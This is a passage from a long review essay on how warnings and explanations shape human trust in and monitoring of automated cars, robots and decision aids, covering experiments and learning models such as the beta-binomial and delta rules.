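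An experiment by Bliss and Acton, which Russell and colleagues review, suggests that unfavourable information can make people check more. Drivers in a simulator learned beforehand how reliable their collision alarm was. Those whose alarm was right half the time checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving than those with a perfect alarm, and had fewer collisions. But the alarms differed in actual reliability, so the drivers could have learned caution from the false alarms rather than from the advance information.

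Victor and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment with a more favourable introduction. They told thirty drivers that the car could drive itself the whole way, but that they should still supervise it. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the dummy car appeared, and avoided a collision because the test car in this experiment braked by itself.

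None of the 16 drivers with the two-page manual looked away for more than eight seconds. Their median share of off-road glances longer than two seconds was also lower, at 7.0% compared with 11.3%. But these drivers also received a dashboard message whenever they looked away for too long, and the car slowed slightly if they ignored it. The messages are probably the main reason for the shorter glances, since they acted directly on where people looked.

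### Recognition and action

Better monitoring does not guarantee that a supervisor will act. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, the drivers then completed twelve trials on a test track, in which they texted, watched videos or simply drove. During the seventh trial, either the car began to leave its lane or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one. Training had no detectable effect on how quickly drivers responded, although those with high expectations were more likely to have their hands off the wheel just before the event.

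This null result rules out only a large effect. With 24 drivers for each combination of training and emergency, the experiment could easily have missed a delay of a few tenths of a second, which is long enough to matter on the road.

Some drivers watched the slow vehicle without braking and told Russell and colleagues that they wanted to "see what the car would do". This happened in every combination of training and capability, so low expectations did not prevent it. Waiting was partly reasonable, because the adaptive cruise control could handle this event, but it used up some of the time the drivers would have needed if the system had failed.

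The drivers in Victor and colleagues' study had little time to spare. They could first see the bag or dummy car on a curve, more than ten seconds ahead, but then the leading car hid it. When the leading car swerved, the object was about 60 metres away, or three seconds at their speed. A driver who waited two of those seconds for their own car to react had one second left to grasp the wheel and steer.

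Reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not detectably reduce crashes either. Of the 60 drivers who had received the training, 30 also got these reminders, and nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without reminders. Pipkorn and colleagues later timed each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, steering and braking, and found that the hands-on requirement did not make people respond any earlier. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, and some hit the object without touching the wheel at all.

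The drivers also showed surprise at the dummy car earlier than at the smaller garbage bag, but they started to steer at about the same point for both, so noticing an object earlier did not lead them to act earlier. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation made little consistent difference to when people first looked at a hazard, but drivers of the automated car made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, with less time left before a collision.

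### The expectation-mismatch account

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, a difference between what the driver expects the automation to do and what it does. On this account, the drivers saw the object and could have avoided it, but believed the car would deal with it. A driver supervising the automation has to understand that they need to act, and neither looking at the road nor holding the wheel tells them that.

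The account draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and responds mainly to errors in those predictions. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) applies this theory to driving. A driver following another car on an otherwise empty motorway expects the car's image to stay the same size. If the image grows, the driver can remove the error either by accepting that the gap is closing or by braking until the image stops growing.

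Suppose a driver believes an automated car will brake for an obstacle. The driver expects the obstacle's image to grow for a moment and then stop growing, so at first the growth matches what the driver expects. The mismatch arises only when the car fails to start braking, and by then it may be too late. This would explain how a driver can look straight at a bag, know what it is, and do nothing.

Trust ratings fit the account. After the drive, Victor and colleagues asked participants how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who had crashed averaged 6.24 out of 7, while the others averaged 3.84. Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and that high-trust drivers generally responded later or not at all.

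But the drivers gave these ratings after the event. Those who had just hit the garbage bag may have said they trusted the car because that was more comfortable than admitting they weren't paying attention. Those who had just steered around it may have inferred that they had never trusted the car much. Ratings taken a few minutes before the obstacle appeared would be much better evidence that trust caused the delay.

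The drivers who crashed were also less attentive than the phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's full title suggests. Of the 16 who crashed after the training, 38% glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the 44 who avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a separate analysis of the half-hour before the event, which found low visual attention to the road ahead in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Inattention may therefore have contributed to many of the crashes. One could extend the mismatch account by adding that people who expect the car to cope also look away more, but it would then no longer describe a purely mental failure in people who were watching properly.

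Some drivers may have looked at the object without registering it. Of the 21 who crashed, ten said they had not noticed it until the leading car swerved, although their eyes had been on it when it first became visible. Inattentional blindness, the failure to perceive something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere, would also explain these reports. Victor and colleagues mention this possibility but think an incorrect prediction is more likely, though they acknowledge that their explanation has yet to be tested.

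Drivers on a public road might also behave differently. A safety driver sat in the back of the test car, the objects were soft, and there was no other traffic. A few participants said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two decided not to intervene. These participants understood the situation quite well, and they were partly trusting the experiment.

A larger gap in the evidence is that every driver whose car failed to avoid an obstacle had been warned beforehand. The 30 drivers in the earlier experiment had only brief instructions, but their car braked by itself. The 28% crash rate therefore shows how often drivers crashed despite a warning, but not how much the warnings helped. If, for example, 60% of unwarned drivers would have crashed, the manual and the training together prevented more than half of the collisions. The experiments also cannot establish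 whether the training worked better than the manual. The crash rate was 27% with the training and 31% with the manual, but only 16 people were in the manual group, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

The account is probably right about some of the drivers. Eleven of the 16 who crashed after the training said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene, and one recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". A better test would stop half of the drivers shortly before the obstacle and ask what the car would do about an object on the road. If many of the trained drivers in that half answered correctly, and the drivers who were not stopped still crashed as often as before, the problem would be that drivers failed to apply what they knew.

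These results appear to conflict with those of Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who found that no driver given the trust-lowering introduction crashed. One likely reason is that their Level 3 car issued a takeover request, so the introduction only had to make drivers ready to respond. Victor and colleagues' car gave no signal, so the warning also had to help drivers recognise when to take over. Differences in drivers' practice, and between a simulator and a real car, could also have contributed.

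However, a takeover request does not always lead to a safe takeover. Six other drivers in Körber, Baseler and Bengler's study crashed despite receiving one. In a simulator study by Banks and Stanton that Russell and colleagues review, nearly a quarter of drivers failed to regain control after a request. Banks and Stanton had told the drivers that a request meant the system was struggling, not that it had failed. This mild description may not explain the failures to regain control, because the display also left drivers unsure whether the automation was still on.

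### Trust after an expected failure

Warnings may also protect trust, because a failure may damage it more when it surprises people. People who lose too much trust may stop using a system that is still useful. The Ulm experiment is the most direct test of whether warnings protect trust. Its drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of several overtaking manoeuvres. Between two of the ratings, some of the cars malfunctioned. They gave visual and audible alerts, indicated, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

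| Group | Drivers | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, malfunction | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Prepared, malfunction | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Unprepared, no malfunction | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Prepared, no malfunction | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Among the unprepared drivers, trust fell by 0.47 points after the malfunction and had almost recovered by the next rating, a statistically significant pattern (p = 0.039). Among the prepared drivers, trust fell by only 0.08 points, and the pattern was not significant (p = 0.199). The researchers concluded that information about the malfunction had prevented the loss of trust.

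The groups are too small for much confidence in that conclusion. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ, and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the unprepared drivers' dip was larger. Trust also fell by 0.12 points in the prepared group that had no malfunction, which gives some idea of how much ratings varied without one. The researchers suspected that a longer questionnaire at that point had made people more critical.

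The prepared drivers had both heard about the malfunction and experienced it in practice, so either the explanation or the practice could have protected their trust. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, all 31 participants experienced a malfunction in the practice drive, but nobody told them what had caused it. When 16 of them experienced another malfunction in the main drive, their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74. Practice alone therefore did not prevent a dip, which suggests that the explanation mattered. The comparison is only indirect, because the earlier drive also included takeover requests and a different game.

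The warning did not make people distrust the car from the start. Before the main drive, average trust was 5.19 in the prepared groups and 5.33 in the unprepared ones, a difference that was far from significant. This is reassuring for manufacturers who fear that an honest list of limits will put customers off. It is less welcome for anyone who wants the list to make drivers more careful, but the researchers did not measure reliance, so it is unknown whether the prepared drivers watched the road more or less than the others.

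### When trust should fall

A failure is evidence about a system. Whether a supervisor should still trust the system afterwards depends on whether they had already taken failures of that kind into account, and on what the system did when it failed. Suppose the hospital tells the technician that the robot gets stuck about once a day. The technician has no reason to trust the robot less after it gets stuck once, but should trust it less if it gets stuck five times before lunch, however well the information sheet explained the cause.

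In the Ulm experiments, it was fairly reasonable for drivers to keep trusting the car. It detected its own malfunction, told the driver and stopped safely, as the researchers had said it would. A prepared driver could see this as proof that the safe mode worked. On Victor and colleagues' test track, however, the car carried on as if the garbage bag were not there. A driver who still trusted the car after that would need a good reason to think it would respond differently to the next object.

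An explanation can also lead people to excuse errors they should take seriously. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked people to decide whether a photograph of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when its performance did not justify this.

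Knowing why an aid errs is most useful when people can tell in advance which cases it will get wrong. The warning about white lorries makes this possible in principle, because a driver can see a lorry coming and watch the car more closely until it has passed. If the technician learned only that "unusual sensor readings" sometimes confuse the robot, they could explain any error afterwards but could not predict when one would happen. Such an explanation could raise trust in every situation, including those where the robot is likely to fail.

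An average trust rating cannot distinguish between these effects. In Lee and See's terms, a good warning should increase the temporal specificity of trust, so that trust falls when a white lorry comes near and returns to its earlier level once the lorry has passed. The Ulm researchers asked for one overall rating after each manoeuvre. A future experiment could measure trust near lorries and on open road separately, and record where drivers look in each case. If the warning changed neither trust nor gaze near lorries, it would be doubtful whether preserving the overall rating after a malfunction was a benefit.

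People adjust without an explanation when they can see the danger. Ebinger and colleagues deliberately told their drivers nothing about the car's limits, to see how well they would adapt on their own. The drivers adapted considerably, as their trust fell during the drive in which the car swerved in the rain. A manual therefore adds little by telling drivers to be careful when the car is already weaving in a downpour. It can be more useful for explaining limits that have no visible sign, such as a sensor that ignores stationary objects, but drivers will also find these limits the hardest to recognise at the right moment.

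In the same experiment, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time without explanation, yet drivers' trust eventually recovered fully. If trust recovers anyway, a warning that prevents the dip only spares drivers a short period of discomfort and perhaps some unnecessary takeovers. Such a warning matters more if people can abandon the system altogether, since someone who switches it off will not see it working again.

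It is also debatable whether such a complete recovery was desirable. The drivers did not know why the car had swerved, so they could not tell whether the cause had gone away. Ebinger and colleagues argue that drivers would benefit from help in recalibrating their trust after a failure. This might mean telling them either that the cause has gone or that it is still there and they should keep watching.

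For safety, how people behave after a failure matters more than how much they say they trust the system. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, drivers in every group were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road after the emergency than before it. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so the ratings alone would not have shown that they were supervising the car better.

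That lesson may not carry over to other kinds of failure. Fifteen minutes before they met the garbage bag, Victor and colleagues' 16 drivers with the manual had been in the car when it drifted into the next lane. Six of them did not steer it back, and the car eventually returned by itself. Although all 16 had recently seen the automation fail, five of them hit the bag. Perhaps they had regained their trust, or perhaps they could not tell from a lane drift that corrected itself whether the car could detect a bag.

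## Why an introduction counts for less as observations accumulate

The drivers who hit the garbage bag had learned about their car from a warning and from half an hour of smooth driving. Learning models describe how people combine such sources, and therefore how quickly an introduction should lose its influence. The simplest model treats an introduction as experience the supervisor already had.

### An introduction as imagined observations

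The beta-binomial model applies to a system that either succeeds or fails on each run, with a fixed probability of success. It represents a supervisor's belief about that probability as a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* work like counts of past successes and failures. The supervisor's estimate of the probability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each time they watch a run, they add 1 to *a* if it succeeds or to *b* if it fails.

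Suppose the hospital tells the technician that the robot completes 90% of its deliveries without help, and the technician trusts this as much as if they had watched 20 deliveries and seen 18 succeed. Their belief then starts as Beta(18, 2). In general, after n real observations, an introduction worth k imagined ones has a weight of k/(k + n) in the technician's estimate, and the observed success rate has the rest.

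A second technician hears nothing and starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely and gives an estimate of 0.50. The robot's true success rate is 75%. If both technicians see exactly that share of successes, their estimates change as follows:

| Deliveries watched | Weight of the introduction | Estimate if told 90% | Estimate if told nothing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
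| 0 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.208 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.825 | 0.727 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 17% | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.030 |

The gap shrinks by about three quarters over the first 20 deliveries. Most of that change comes from the uninformed technician, who learns quickly because they started with no firm belief. The informed technician loses some confidence over the same period, but more slowly.

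The table doesn't show the effect of luck. If three of the first four deliveries failed, the uninformed technician's estimate would drop from 0.50 to 0.33, far too low, while the informed technician's would drop from 0.90 to 0.79, close to the robot's true reliability. On average, across good and bad luck, the informed technician's estimate is more accurate (by mean squared error) for about the first 25 deliveries, even though the introduction overstated the robot's reliability by 15 points.

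The value of k differs from person to person, and researchers can try to measure it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju asked 240 people how likely an AI system's next answer was to be correct, and what they would say after seeing one correct answer and after seeing one incorrect answer. In the beta-binomial model, the last two figures should differ by 1/(k + 1). Someone who starts at 90%, and would move to 90.5% after a correct answer or 85.7% after an incorrect one, has a k of 20. But in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers could estimate k from people's answers in only 440 of 720 cases.

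It is also unclear what counts as one observation. Before the third map in Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, participants had watched the robot cross two maps. If each crossing was one observation and the explanation was worth 20 observations, the explanation should still have had 91% of its weight. It would have lost half its weight only if it had been worth two crossings. But each crossing took the robot over many squares, so participants may have made dozens of observations. The model therefore fits both fast and slow fading in that experiment, and does not explain the result unless someone defines an observation and measures the explanation's worth, k, in that unit.

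### Rare failures and unwatched runs

In the formula k/(k + n), n includes only observations that bear on what the introduction describes. Suppose the information sheet warns that the robot fails to stop for a person once in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing no such failure in 200 runs is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A technician would have to watch about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

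Two hundred runs without a failure are only weak evidence against a warning that the robot fails once in 1,000 runs. A technician who initially gave even odds to the warning being right and to the robot never failing in this way should still give the warning a 45% chance of being right. But experience cannot confirm the warning until a failure happens, and the technician may come to discount it in the meantime. If they initially treated the warning as equivalent to 1,000 runs of experience, their estimate of the failure rate falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200 after the 200 runs. If they treated it as equivalent to 20 runs, their estimate falls to 1 in 11,000. A warning about a rare failure may therefore keep its influence longer if it includes the number of test runs the manufacturer did.

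A supervisor should take a warning about a particular situation less seriously only after seeing the system in that situation. Drivers on the Swedish test track followed another car for half an hour, which should not have weakened the warning about objects, but some seem to have treated the drive as evidence of how the system would handle objects too.

An introduction can also lead people to watch less, which slows the correction of any error in what they were told. Suppose the technician who heard the 90% figure watches only one delivery in five, while the uninformed technician watches them all. After 100 deliveries, the first has seen 20 and estimates 0.825, while the second has seen 100 and estimates 0.745. The gap is 0.080, compared with 0.030 if both had watched every delivery. If the first technician assumes that the 80 unwatched deliveries all went well, their estimate rises to 0.94,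 which is further from the truth than the 90% they were told.

The drivers whom Körber, Baseler and Bengler encouraged to trust their car looked at the road less, so this problem is realistic. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures checking directly, but in teams of AI agents, not people. The more capable agents checked a teammate's work about 60–85% less once that teammate had proved reliable. After a single failure they checked more, and their trust returned only gradually.

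The effect of an overly pessimistic introduction should fade sooner, because people who expect trouble watch the system more and so see more successes. This doesn't hold if they distrust it so much that they refuse to use it.

### The delta rule

The beta-binomial model gives a failure last month the same weight as a failure this morning, which makes sense only if the system never changes. The delta rule, a standard model of learning in psychology, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

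new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, a technician's estimate of 0.80 falls to 0.72 after a failure or rises to 0.82 after a success.

Under this rule, the starting estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n observations. If α is 0.03, an introduction keeps 54% of its weight after 20 observations and 5% after 100, compared with 50% and 17% in the worked example above. Early observations lose weight in the same way, so the information sheet and the robot's first week both eventually have little effect on the technician's estimate. The beta-binomial model is also a delta rule, but its learning rate shrinks with every observation, so its estimates settle, which they never do with a constant learning rate.

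The two-kernel delta rule assumes that a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, both with the same starting point. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one if the two differ by more than some threshold, because a gap that large suggests that the system has changed.

For example, suppose both estimates are 0.80, the learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold is 0.30. After one failure, the slow estimate is 0.78 and the fast one is 0.52, so the person still answers 0.78. After a second failure, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.34. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person answers 0.34. A success then brings the gap back below the threshold, and the person returns to the slow estimate, now 0.76. Confidence has fallen and recovered within three runs, and most of the introduction's influence has survived. A sharp fall in confidence after a failure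 therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped believing what they heard at the start.

### The vessel-classification data

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) compares eight learning models on data from three earlier experiments, in which 240 students each classified 120 or 160 vessels on a display with recommendations from an automated aid. After each vessel, they saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without notice, for example from 90% to 30% and back.

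The researchers fitted every model to each student's estimates separately and compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed delta rule had the best total score in seven conditions and the second best in the eighth, where one unusual student changed the ranking. It scored best even in the condition where the aid was 75% reliable throughout, though the students could not have known that its reliability would stay constant.

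The simple Bayesian model did badly because it cannot produce a recency effect, in which the latest outcome strongly influences the estimate. The students' estimates were clearly higher just after a correct recommendation than just after a wrong one, but in the worked example, a single failure after 100 deliveries would lower the informed technician's estimate by less than one percentage point. The ordinary delta rule also did poorly, because a learning rate high enough to match the reaction to the latest outcome reduced the weight of earlier outcomes too quickly.

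The students differed a lot. For 83% of them, one model clearly fit best. Depending on the condition, that model was one of the two delta rules for 26% to 61% of these students, and the simple Bayesian model for at most 9%. For 9% to 37%, it was a model in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, and then change it abruptly. For 7% to 47%, it was a model with no learning. An average curve that shows the effect of an introduction fading may therefore describe few of the people whose data went into it.

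The average fitted slow learning rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition. At those rates, a starting estimate loses half its weight after roughly 17 to 69 observations.

Only the third experiment included an introduction. Its students heard at the outset that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, and their fitted starting estimates averaged 0.77 to 0.84. In one condition of the first experiment, the aid was also 90% reliable at the start, but the students weren't told this, and their starting estimate still averaged 0.78. The announcement may therefore have added very little. This is weak evidence, because it compares different experiments and the researchers inferred the starting estimates from later judgements. But it suggests that the worked example exaggerates the initial gap by starting the uninformed technician at 0.50. If people already assume that automation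 is fairly reliable, a favourable figure raises their initial estimate only slightly, so there is little effect to fade as observations accumulate.

These students had no other task and saw the right answer after every vessel. A supervisor who has other work to do and rarely finds out whether the system was right would probably learn more slowly.

### Beliefs that do not move

Biswas and colleagues' participants did three tasks with an AI assistant, ten trials each, and rated its chance of being correct after every trial. On average, they adjusted their ratings about half as much as they would have under the Bayesian model. When the researchers reanalyzed the 7,200 trials, they found that 67.3% of the ratings had not changed at all. When participants did change a rating, they adjusted it by 95% of the Bayesian amount on average. Leaving out the unchanged ratings necessarily raises the average,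 so the 95% figure does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention.

They also compared models on 656 of the ten-trial sequences. A model with no updating fitted best in 35.5% of them, one with different learning rates for good and bad news in 26.1%, and the standard Bayesian model in 0.9%. Ten trials are too few to identify a model with confidence. When the researchers simulated people who never update, their method classified them correctly only 60% of the time.

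People's beliefs may change even when their ratings don't, because they round to the nearest ten or don't bother to move the slider for a small change. Still, people who never changed a rating were less accurate by the end of a task. They were wrong by 29.5 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others, though the two groups had started out about equally wrong.

If an introduction's average effect has halved, every supervisor may half believe it, or half of them may have stopped believing it while the rest believe it as firmly as on the first day. In the second case, an employer who repeats or corrects the introduction for everyone will waste the time of half the staff.

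Inertia also appears when people use individual recommendations. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, then revise their judgement after an AI recommendation. People who already leaned clearly towards the AI's answer hardly changed their judgement, while those who had been confident of the opposite changed theirs most. About half the participants had received details of the AI's training and accuracy beforehand, and they showed the same pattern as the rest. The study measured beliefs about the photographs, not about the AI's reliability, but the result is a reason to doubt that a reliability figure changes how people treat each recommendation.

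### Uneven responses to success and failure

Researchers often say that people lose trust faster than they gain it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people did 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an imperfect aid. On a scale from 0 to 100, their trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after an error and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation. It took two to four correct recommendations to make up for one error.

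Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even if people give both equal weight, because someone who expects success is more surprised by a failure and so learns more from it. For a person whose trust is 75, a delta rule with a single learning rate of 0.06 predicts a fall of 4.5 points after a failure and a rise of 1.5 after a success, which is close to what the experiment found. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) likewise reports that people with higher trust lost more of it after a robot failed.

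*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) provides better evidence that failures carry extra weight. Guo and Yang modified the beta-binomial model so that a success adds one amount to a and a failure adds a different amount to b. They fitted it to 39 people who rated their trust in simulated drones after each of 100 trials. For most of them, failures had the larger weight. The model already allows for surprise, so surprise alone cannot explain this, but a general reluctance to give high ratings would produce the same result.

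In Guo and Yang's model, the introduction's influence still fades, but the supervisor's estimate no longer approaches the robot's true success rate. If each failure counts twice as much as a success, the supervisor of a robot that succeeds 75% of the time ends up with an estimate of 60%. A supervisor who started with an accurate introduction would therefore gradually become less accurate with experience.

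Not everyone gives failures more weight. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) studied 51 people supervising a simulated swarm of search robots. About 33% fitted the "quick to lose, slow to gain" description and about 8% fitted the reverse. The trust of the other 59% persisted about equally well through good and bad performance, though it still reacted more strongly to bad performance. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), whether errors or correct answers changed trust more depended on the AI. When the AI was overconfident, people's baseline trust had a learning rate of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. In another condition, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51. People seem to learn most from whichever outcome is more informative about the system.

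Even when failures have extra weight, trust can grow if they are rare. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave each failure 1.5 times the impact of a success. At 90% reliability, the simulated people's total trust losses were only 13% of their total gains. This result only shows what follows from the simulation's assumptions, but it illustrates how a long run of successes can outweigh a warning despite occasional failures.

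### From belief to attention

These models predict what a supervisor believes, but an employer usually cares about where the supervisor looks. That depends on the supervisor's beliefs, the time or effort a look takes, and what it might prevent. Suppose the technician takes two seconds to look at the robot and an hour to clean up after a missed intrusion into the yellow zone. If a look always prevents the intrusion, it is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 2 in 3,600, or 1 in 1,800. A technician whose estimate of that chance falls tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, should keep looking, but one whose estimate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11,000 should stop. An introduction's effect on monitoring may therefore end long before or long after its effect on belief.

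Stated trust can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange. The automated aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. When people disagreed with the aid, those in the first group became more likely to adopt its answer, and those in the second became less likely to. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own. Trust ratings did not change detectably in either group, so a learning model fitted to those ratings would have missed the change in behaviour.

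Another assumption in the models is that everyone agrees on what a failure is. But an explanation can change what people count as a failure, as Rosenthal and Carter's malfunction ratings suggest. Two supervisors who watch the same run may then record different outcomes, and more observations will not necessarily make their estimates converge.

Most of these models count observations and ignore the time between them. In the beta-binomial model, a technician's belief is the same after a two-week holiday as before it. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use a model of memory instead. Each experience with the system leaves a memory that weakens with time and strengthens with repetition. People blend the memories that best match the current situation into an expectation, and rely on the automation if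 they expect it to do better than the alternatives. On this account, an information sheet that the technician read once would have little influence among hundreds of newer memories, unless something about the situation brought it to mind.

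## How long introductions last over days, weeks and months

In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, any advantage from the explanation was gone after participants had watched the robot for about two minutes. A hospital or a car maker needs to know how much of an introduction's effect remains after a month, and only studies that test the same people again on later days can measure that.

An introduction's effects on beliefs, trust and behaviour may last for different lengths of time. After a month, a laboratory technician might have forgotten the introduction's warning that a robot can miss glass doors, trust the robot more than on the first day, and still look up out of habit whenever it passes. A study would then find that the introduction had worn off if it tested only the technician's memory, but not if it recorded only their glances.

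### A false reliability figure over two and four days

Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told some participants that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

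Before they started, each group expected the reliability it had been told. After the first day, the estimates of people who had heard 90% no longer differed detectably from the true 75%. Those who had heard 60% kept rating the aid below its true reliability until the end of both experiments. But the groups differed little in how they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

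Other evidence also suggests that people correct inflated expectations quickly. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues asked 28 young adults what they thought of automated driving, showed them two newspaper articles and a video about it, and then gave them a 45-minute drive in a simulator. Participants rated how enjoyable automated driving is at 2.6 out of 5 initially, 3.1 after the articles and video, and 2.5 after the drive. Their average trust hardly changed, at 4.9, 5.1 and 5.1 out of 7 at the same three points. Everyone saw the same material, so the study could not compare their changes with those of people who had seen none.

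### Why the low figure lasted longer

Both false figures were wrong by 15 points. The beta-binomial model, which treats an introduction as imagined observations, predicts that their effects should fade equally fast if people give them equal credence. The effect of the low figure should fade sooner if it makes people watch more closely. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that it lasted longer. Use differed little between the groups, so perhaps the people who had heard 60% did not watch more closely.

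Given other research, the most likely explanation is that people underrate imperfect automation whatever they have heard about it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes this as a common finding, and Guo and Yang's model of trust in drones, in which failures count for more than successes, would produce it. Suppose that after a day this tendency lowers everyone's estimate by 6 points, and that the false figures still pull estimates 6 points towards them. People told 90% would then rate the aid at 75%, its true reliability, while those told the truth would rate it at 69% and those told 60% would rate it at 63%. The first group would seem perfectly calibrated only because two errors had cancelled out, and the false figure they heard would still be influencing them as much as the other false figure influenced the 60% group.

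If this is right, the effect of hearing the high figure also lasted, but it is hidden when people's final estimates are compared with the aid's true reliability instead of with those of the people who had heard 75%. If both groups ended up below the true figure, but the 90% group ended up higher than the 75% group, neither introduction had worn off.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people may underrate an aid because they expect it to be perfect (a "perfect automation" schema) and so react too strongly to its errors. This could explain why people who were told the aid would be right 90% of the time quickly lost confidence in it. It does not explain well why the effect of the low figure lasted, because people who were told the aid would be wrong 40% of the time had no reason to expect perfection.

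Part of the asymmetry could be rational. Suppose the aid is right 15 times out of 20. That record is about 6.3 times more probable if the aid's reliability is 75% than if it is 90%, but only 2.7 times more probable than if it is 60%. Someone who believes a figure until the odds against it reach 20 to 1 would need about 32 observations to reject 90% and about 60 to reject 60%. However, four days of use should normally provide enough evidence to reject both figures, so this difference would explain a delay in correcting the belief better than a failure to correct it.

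The low figure may also have given participants more new information. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, asked 53 students how often automated systems in general perform as intended, then described a particular warehouse management system to them in either favourable or unfavourable terms. The favourable description raised expectations from 90% to 95%, and the unfavourable one lowered them from 87% to 72%. If Barg-Walkow and Rogers' participants started with similar beliefs, the 90% figure was close to what they already expected, while the 60% figure made them change their minds. They may also have found the low figure more credible, since a supplier has little reason to criticise its own product. Nobody has shown that greater credibility makes a belief last longer, but the beta-binomial model predicts it.

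Expectations also varied much more among the students who read the unfavourable description, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 4 among those who read the favourable one. A low average in Barg-Walkow and Rogers' experiments could therefore come from a few people who took the 60% figure very seriously, while most had corrected it.

### From belief to use

People who thought less of the aid used it about as much as everyone else, perhaps because a busy person may prefer a poor aid to none. According to research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid tends to do more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70–75%. Someone who knew this and believed the 60% figure would have ignored the aid, but few people are likely to make that calculation while doing two tasks.

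Other experiments found that false reliability figures affect use briefly, so Barg-Walkow and Rogers probably go too far in concluding that such figures do not appear to affect it. Mayer and colleagues studied how younger and older adults used automated warning systems. They distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which they use in the narrower sense of carrying on while the alarm is silent. People used the system differently depending on how it was described to them, and this difference lasted through some of the system's successes and failures. It apparently disappeared with further experience, as people began to base their use on the errors they had seen.

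Mayer and colleagues also review an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann. People searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid labelled either an "expert" or a "novice". When the aid was 70% reliable, people followed the expert more at first, then less as they saw its errors. When it was 90% reliable, the label made no difference. These results suggest that a description affects use mostly in the early trials, so averaging over a whole day could easily hide the effect.

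### One cruise control system, three descriptions

Beggiato and Krems followed drivers for longer, in an experiment also reported in Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. They all used the same adaptive cruise control, which could not handle every situation because its sensors were limited. Seventeen drivers received a correct description of the system, 17 received an idealised description that left out the potential problems, and 17 received a description that included problems that never occurred.

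What the drivers believed about the system converged. With experience, everyone's mental model moved towards that of the drivers with the correct description. Trust did not converge in the same way:

- **Correct description:** trust rose steadily.
- **Problems that never occurred:** trust started lower, then also rose steadily.
- **Idealised description:** trust started slightly higher, then kept falling and did not recover.

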